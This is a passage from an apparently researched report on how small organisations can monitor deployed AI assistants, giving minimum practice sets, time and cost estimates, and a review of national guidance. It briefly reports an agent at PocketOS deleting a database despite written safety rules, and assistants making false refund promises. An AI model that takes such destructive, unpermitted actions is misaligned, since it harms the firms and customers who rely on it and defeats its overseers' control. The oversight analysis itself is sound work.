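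Feedback is more promising. Participants fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first half of the study and 51 percent in the second, after learning how their earlier solutions had performed. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

A better display may not make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people checked records of an agent's work. With the existing display, participants missed small but important errors. With a new design that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

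Older research on government algorithms, such as risk scores for criminal defendants, supports the same conclusion. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policy documents and concludes that most evidence contradicts their assumption that people can reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes. It argues that such policies create a false sense of security and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for harm.

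None of these studies involved a shop clerk approving refunds, which is often simpler than checking code. But even a careful clerk or a judge model needs the current policy from another source to catch a wrong refund period.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists ways to make approval more than a formality. Approvers can reach their own judgment before seeing the system's recommendation, and give a reason whether they agree or disagree. They also need a manageable workload, and someone should audit a sample of the recommendations they agreed with.

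With about five refunds a day, the example firm can do most of this. The approver can look up the order and the current policy before opening the assistant's suggestion. Once a week, a colleague can add a refund request with a deliberate mistake and record whether the approver stops it. The colleague should then tell the approver the result and cancel the request if it was approved.

### Vendor certificates

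Vendors often advertise a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor assesses a company's controls over customer data, or certification to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Neither one measures whether an assistant gives correct answers, so neither would change if the assistant started promising false refunds.

Certificates don't guarantee security either. TechInformed reports that LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting products to different models, was advertising SOC 2 and ISO 27001 around the time of a malware incident in March 2026. That does not prove the certificates were wrong, since a company with good controls can still suffer an attack.

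A separate dispute concerns how some companies obtained their certificates. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an anonymous whistleblower's unproven allegation that Delve, a compliance automation startup that worked with LiteLLM, fabricated evidence and sent customers to auditors who approved reports without proper checks. Delve denies issuing fake reports and says that independent auditors write the final ones. IANS notes that companies that relied on a flawed certificate may be liable.

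A certificate can help a firm choose between vendors, but it doesn't replace the deployer's own records. Sharma makes the same point about the duties of deployers of high-risk systems under the EU AI Act.

### What paperwork is good for

A written policy alone would not have stopped any of the ten incidents. PocketOS had written safety rules for its agent, and the agent still deleted the database. But such a document can be useful in ways the table does not measure.

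A written record can establish who is responsible. Sharma finds that companies often present an organizational chart as proof of human oversight, and argues that they should instead name the reviewer and record what that person may decide, when they should intervene and whom they should contact. These details, which fit on one page for the example firm, help it pass the parts of the test about who sees a failure and who can act on it.

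Writing things down can also reveal systems that a firm has forgotten it uses and so isn't monitoring. When Sharma asks a room of people to list the AI systems they use, they name three or four obvious ones. Then someone from human resources mentions a screening tool they are trying out, and someone from legal mentions software that classifies contracts.

After an incident, dated records make it easier to find the cause and the people affected. They may also help in a legal dispute. Schneier argues that security theater can protect an organization from lawsuits, because juries respond to feelings as well as facts. A record of tests and repairs probably protects a firm better than theater does, since it shows that the firm took care, while a policy that nobody followed could make the firm look worse.

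Paperwork still has to be worth the time it takes. If all three people at the example firm spend half an hour a month discussing a policy, they use an hour and a half of the eight or nine hours they have for monitoring. Instructions for switching off the assistant are worth that much time because someone will need them in an emergency, but a page of general principles probably isn't.

### The problem with hindsight

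The table overrates some practices because its author knew what had gone wrong. Suppose an assistant answers questions about 400 rules and the fixed test set covers 100 of them. If each rule is equally likely to go wrong, the tests have a one-in-four chance of covering the next faulty rule. Once the fault is public, the missing question looks obvious, which makes it easy to mark the fault as "caught". Wu's automatic checks had the same gap. They blocked repeat failures far better than they caught new ones.

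The table probably understates the value of other practices. News reports and incident databases mostly cover dramatic failures, so they rarely include cases where a safeguard worked. A hard limit that stops a thief at €100 is unlikely to make the news. The results also depend on which incidents the table includes. Output filters would look better if half of the rows involved users writing threats.

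Schneier warns that defenses designed around the last terrorist attack work only if someone correctly guesses the next one. The same applies to thieves who steal keys, because they can change their methods. It applies less to accidents, because something like an expired help page doesn't adapt to the firm's checks. Past accidents are therefore a better guide to future accidents than past attacks are to future attacks.

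A firm can get better evidence by planting faults in its system. It could change a delivery price in a test copy and run the fixed tests, add an invented faulty conversation to the weekly sample, or send an urgent report through the public form on a Sunday. Before each trial, someone should write down which practice should reveal the fault, who should notice it and how soon.

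## The smallest adequate set of practices, by type of product

The minimum set of practices depends on the harm a failure can cause, so a practice that catches serious failures in one product can be a waste of time in another. For example, reading outputs every week may be the only way to discover that a public chatbot is giving customers a false refund period, but it adds little for a tool whose user already reads all of its output.

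### Four types of product

| Type | Example | What a failure can do | Set-up time | Weekly time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal drafting aid | A tool that drafts emails for staff to edit | Put a mistake in front of a customer if the user misses it | 2 hours | 5 minutes |
| Public question-answering bot | A town library's search assistant | Mislead many people before anyone notices | 28 hours | 70 minutes |
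| Product that takes actions or handles money | The example firm's assistant, which can issue refunds | Lose money or data, or cancel the wrong order | 37 hours | 110 minutes |
| Product for children or for people who may be in danger | An eating disorder charity's chatbot | Contribute to an injury or a death | More than 37 hours | Almost 8 hours, plus a person on duty |

The times are estimates. Those for the three public types assume 500 conversations a day.

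The safeguards a product needs depend on how it is used, even when the software is the same. *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), from Australia's National Artificial Intelligence Centre, contrasts using ChatGPT to draft marketing emails with using it to assess job applications. A tool that ranks applicants affects people's lives, so it needs at least the third type's safeguards even if only staff see its output. The long version of the guidance lists questions that can help place a product in the right type, such as whether an output has a legal or significant effect on someone, whether children use the system and whether it acts without human oversight. It adds that risk rises when a long time passes between a failure and its discovery.

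### What the example firm needs

The example firm's assistant belongs to the third type. This table lists its minimum set of practices in the order to add them, along with a failure each one is meant to address.

| | Practice | Failure | Set-up hours | Minutes a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hard limits at the provider and in the firm's own software | A thief uses the firm's key | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Narrow tool permissions, with a person approving refunds | The assistant refunds the wrong order | 4 | 0 |
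| 3 | Off switch and contact form | The assistant gives out customers' addresses on a Sunday | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | Log with automatic deletion | An unknown number of customers get a false promise | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | Report button, and a mailbox with two readers | A fault is too rare for a sample to find | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | Fixed test set | An old fault returns with a new model | 6 | 10 |
| 7 | Alerts | The assistant stops replying on a Friday night | 4 | 10 |
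| 8 | Release file, and a backup in a separate account | A prompt change goes wrong, or someone deletes the orders | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | Weekly reading | Customers believe a wrong answer | 1 | 85 |
| | Drills and checks | One of the safeguards has stopped working | 0 | 5 |
| | **Total** | | **37** | **110** |

The first three practices limit the damage when nobody is watching, and take only ten hours to set up. A firm that has already launched without them should also start with these three. Reading conversations comes last only because it requires real ones, and it should begin in the first week.

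The set-up estimates allow an hour for a setting or a short document, half a day for a form, a script or an approval step, and a full day for the log. The estimate for the test set also includes two hours for writing 40 questions. A developer who doesn't know the product might take twice as long. At two hours a week, 37 hours of set-up would take more than four months, so it has to be included in the time planned for building the product.

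The weekly figures come from these assumptions:

- Reading takes two minutes for each of 35 conversations, and 15 minutes for notes and grouping.
- Going through failed tests and adding new cases takes ten minutes.
- One alert a week turns out to be harmless and takes ten minutes to check.
- Drills, a yearly rehearsal of restoring the backup, and checks on deletion and public access take about four hours a year, counting both people at each drill.

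The earlier plan of reading 50 conversations used up the whole two hours, so the number has to fall to 35. These could be up to ten that customers reported, ten about refunds and 15 chosen at random. Each week, the ten refund conversations would have a 62 percent chance of including the kettle error, which is still far higher than the chance with 50 random ones.

Cutting the random readings from 20 a week to 15 makes faults nobody suspects harder to find, so the report button matters more. On average, about 233 conversations (3,500 divided by 15) would go wrong before the reader came across one, up from 175.

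The table also leaves out the time for approving refunds. At two minutes each, 35 refunds a week take 70 minutes, which would bring the total to three hours. I count that time as customer service, because someone would have to check refunds even if the firm had no assistant. A firm that disagrees can have ordinary code approve small refunds that clearly meet the policy.

Monitoring adds about $34 a month to the $300 the firm pays for the model: $12 for six runs of the fixed tests, about $11.50 for a test question every 15 minutes, and, at a guess, $10 for storage and backups. Staff time costs far more. At an assumed $40 an hour, 110 minutes a week comes to almost $320 a month, and the set-up time comes to $1,480.

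In a week when nothing serious happens, the set of practices takes an hour and fifty minutes, which fits within the two-hour allowance. A serious error can take more time than that allowance covers. Tracing the customers affected by the kettle error took almost five hours.

The firm can leave out judge models, output filters, statistical drift detection and a second model provider. Each might find or prevent a problem, but it is hard to name a serious, foreseeable failure at a kettle shop that the firm's other practices would miss.

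### Drafting aids and question-answering bots

A drafting aid first needs a spending limit or a fixed-price subscription. It also needs a one-page list of permitted uses and a named person to whom staff report faults. Once a month, that person can spend 20 minutes asking colleagues what the tool got wrong. The firm can leave out the log, the weekly reading, the test set and the alerts, because the user sees every draft.

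Users miss some errors when they review output, though, as the study of coding agents by Dissanayake and colleagues showed. The list of permitted uses should therefore require staff to check prices, dates and policies against the source before sending a draft.

A public question-answering bot needs most of the example firm's set, in the same order. It needs no approval step if it has no tools that change anything. Two alerts are enough, one for spending and one for failed test questions, and saved copies of old prompts and help pages can replace the release file and separate backup. That saves nine hours of set-up. Reading 20 conversations takes 40 minutes, and notes, tests, alerts and checks take another 30.

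Half of those 20 conversations should concern the subject where a wrong answer would do the most harm, such as voting in the case of the town library's bot. A library with 50 conversations a day would read almost 6 percent of them, compared with 1 percent at the example firm. If a bot quotes refund terms or eligibility for benefits, its deployer should read 35 conversations, as the example firm does, because a false promise can cost someone money even if the bot can't issue a payment.

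### Products for children or people in danger

A product of this type needs the practices for a question-answering bot or an action-taking product, whichever applies, and four more before any member of the public uses it:

1. Someone with professional knowledge of the danger writes the tests and tries the product.
2. The page always shows emergency and crisis numbers, without relying on the model to offer them.
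3. A filter alerts a person at once when a conversation suggests danger.
4. That person is on duty whenever the product is open, and can take over the conversation.

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, recommends that deployers define "hard-gates", topics such as self-harm on which even rare failures are unacceptable, and accept no failures on them in testing. Deployers should set the pass mark before testing, so that they aren't tempted to lower it after a disappointing result. IMDA warns that a model can pass and still produce harmful text in unusual cases, so the person on duty is still necessary.

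These additions don't fit into two hours. Checking the 175 weekly false alarms calculated earlier for a filter with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would take almost six hours, bringing the total with the other practices to almost eight. The real number of flags would probably be higher, because people who contact a crisis charity talk about dangerous subjects more often than a shop's customers do. A filter with fewer false alarms may miss too much, as OpenAI's moderation tool did in the medical test described earlier.

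A smaller service is more realistic. An organization with an hour a week for false alarms could check 30 of them, which is about how many a service with 85 conversations a day would produce in a week.

Coverage is harder to reduce, because a service that never closes needs someone on duty for 168 hours a week. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre treats a chatbot that answers simple questions during business hours, when staff can monitor it, as low-risk, but says the risk grows if it runs around the clock without oversight. Shorter hours can make it possible to supervise a crisis chatbot, though they don't make it low-risk. Similarly, a school could open a homework helper only during supervised lessons. An organization that can't provide supervision even for limited hours should instead offer a phone number and a page of advice written by experts.

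### Guidance for small organizations

Small deployers have plenty of official advice, but little of it fits them. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology condensed 7,741 recommendations from 52 documents into 258. Spending half an hour on each would take the example firm more than a year's monitoring time. Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, add practical steps to those recommendations but acknowledge that the result is still one-size-fits-all.

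Several governments have published guidance partly with smaller organizations in mind. Besides the documents from Singapore and Australia, there is the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). In December 2025, Spain's Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2025) announced a series of 16 guides to the EU AI Act. AESIA, the country's AI supervisor, offers them as *Practical guides for compliance with the Artificial Intelligence Act*.

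| | More than the minimum set | Less than the minimum set, or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Tests for bias, data leaks and attacks before release | After release, mainly advice on when to test again |
| Australia | An AI policy, an impact assessment and a register of AI systems | A fallback can wait, and there is no figure for how much to read |
| UK | Security training, threat analysis and a published policy for reporting vulnerabilities | Analyzing the log is only a recommendation |
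| Spain | Detailed guides to logs, monitoring plans and serious incidents for high-risk systems | Nothing for an ordinary support assistant |

The Australian guidance comes closest to the minimum set. Its short version lists 30 actions, 13 of which are for getting started. Those 13 include a monitoring process matched to the risk, a way for people to complain, and a way to pause, roll back or shut down the system. Keeping critical functions running when the AI fails and naming a person responsible for each system come later. A small firm should do both at the start, since a contact form to fall back on takes half a day to set up and naming someone costs nothing.

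Advice alone may not change much. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre cites a 2025 survey in which 78 percent of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI but only 29 percent had adopted the relevant practices. Confidence fell among organizations with 20 to 99 employees.

The British code requires organizations to log system and user actions ("shall") but only recommends that they analyze the logs ("should"), so a firm could meet the logging requirement without anyone reading the logs. It does require organizations to create, test and maintain plans for handling incidents and restoring the system. Because the code deals with security, it largely doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, such as a reply that gives the wrong refund period. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (techUK, 2026) reported in January that the government would soon update the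 code to match a European standard that was based on it.

The accompanying *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, by Sotiropoulos, gives more specific advice. For a small retailer's chatbot, one of its examples, it recommends keeping metadata for a year and not storing full questions and replies unless they are anonymized or necessary for troubleshooting. The year matches the example firm's plan. But the firm needed the text to confirm what it had promised the customer with the kettle, so tracing complaints has to count as troubleshooting.

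**Singapore.** IMDA wrote its kit mainly for testing before release, and one page covers monitoring afterwards. That page lists three occasions for retesting: a scheduled review, feedback that reveals a gap, and a significant change to the product. It doesn't mention alerts, spending or rollback. The kit allows a firm that can't repeat every test to run the whole set once and repeat only the most worrying cases, which would suit a deployer with a slow or expensive product. The example firm's tests cost so little that it can afford to repeat them all.

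The Spanish guides are not binding and cover high-risk systems, such as software for choosing job applicants. A firm that enters a high-risk area can use the guides on logs, monitoring after release and serious incidents. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and AESIA planned to update the guides after that, so a firm should check that it has the current version.

### Whether a firm that cannot monitor should deploy

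Someone might look at these costs and conclude that whoever cannot afford to monitor an AI product should not deploy one. The argument has three premises:

1. Any assistant will sometimes mislead or harm people.
2. A deployer that doesn't monitor its assistant won't find out in time to prevent most of the harm.
3. Nobody should expose others to a risk of harm without being able to notice the harm and stop it.

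The incidents in earlier sections support the first premise. The third is persuasive because the deployer saves the money while its customers bear much of the risk. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants expected some organizations to avoid monitoring because of its cost. One participant also thought deployers had too few requirements or incentives to worry about harm to others.

Defenders of proportionality reply that the other two premises are too broad. The second overlooks failures that someone else can catch, such as a mistake in a draft that the user reads, and failures that software can stop, such as the theft of a key. The third would condemn many ordinary activities. For example, a shop doesn't monitor what customers make of its leaflets, but few people would say it should stop printing them. How much monitoring a deployer should do depends on how bad the harm could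 be, whether anyone can undo it, and how quickly it happens.

If one conversation in 10,000 went seriously wrong without anyone noticing, the example firm would have about 18 such cases a year. If each cost a customer $40, the firm could repay them all for $730, less than a fifth of what it spends on staff time for monitoring. If each put someone's life at risk, no saving on monitoring could justify that risk. The $730 figure assumes that failures are isolated, but in the kettle case a single outdated page misled many customers.

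Not deploying also has drawbacks, because customers may get no answer at night or wait days for an email. IMDA suggests human performance as one standard for judging a product. By that standard, an assistant that makes some mistakes may still be better than the service it replaces.

The reply's weakness is that the deployer decides what is proportionate. The UK code, for example, lets organizations weigh the cost of a safeguard against their own tolerance for risk, even though the people at risk may be their customers. A firm short of money could repeatedly decide that less monitoring was proportionate and eventually do none.

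A fixed minimum for each type of product prevents that. The argument then becomes that a firm should not deploy a product if it cannot afford the minimum for that type, and in this form I think it is right. Its consequences differ by type:

- **Drafting aids:** It rules out almost nobody, because the minimum is a few minutes a week.
- **Question-answering bots:** It rules out an organization that cannot spare about an hour a week. A well-kept page of answers would serve its users better.
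- **Products that take actions:** It usually rules out the tools rather than the whole product. A firm that can't supervise refunds can let the assistant explain them and have staff issue them.
- **Products for children or people in danger:** It applies in full. One conversation can do permanent harm, the person harmed may be unable to recognize or report it, and the minimum doesn't fit into two hours a week. The example firm should not launch such a product, though a charity with trained staff on duty might.

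### When to step up

**More users.** If the example firm's traffic doubled to 7,000 conversations a week and it still read 15 at random, about 467 conversations would typically go wrong before the reader saw an unreported fault. Reading 30 would bring that back to 233, but would add half an hour, for a weekly total of 140 minutes. When traffic doubles, it is therefore a good time to find more staff time or limit the product to fewer subjects. The firm should also reset its alert thresholds and spending limits, which it based on the old volume.

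A bot that only answered questions moves into the third type when it gains a tool that can change something. The new safeguards have to be ready before the firm turns the tool on, and someone should check every action the bot takes for the first week. A person doesn't need to approve each action when the stakes are low. For example, a library can easily cancel a mistaken book reservation made by its assistant. For products that act more independently, Singapore has a separate framework on AI agents, which the AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* lists as updated with case studies in May 2026.

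After a first serious incident, the firm's response should depend on who found the fault and how soon. If the firm's own reading or tests revealed it early, the practices worked, and a new test case may be enough. If a customer or an outsider found it weeks later, the firm should double its reading on that subject for a month and ask which practice should have caught it. After a second serious incident of the same kind within a year, the firm should remove the feature until it has a safeguard that would have stopped both.

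**A new audience.** A product can change type even if the firm doesn't modify it. If the weekly sample shows that schoolchildren have begun telling the library's search assistant about trouble at home, the library is now running a product of the fourth type. It should put a crisis number on the page that day, and then either provide the supervision that type requires or restrict the assistant to questions about books.
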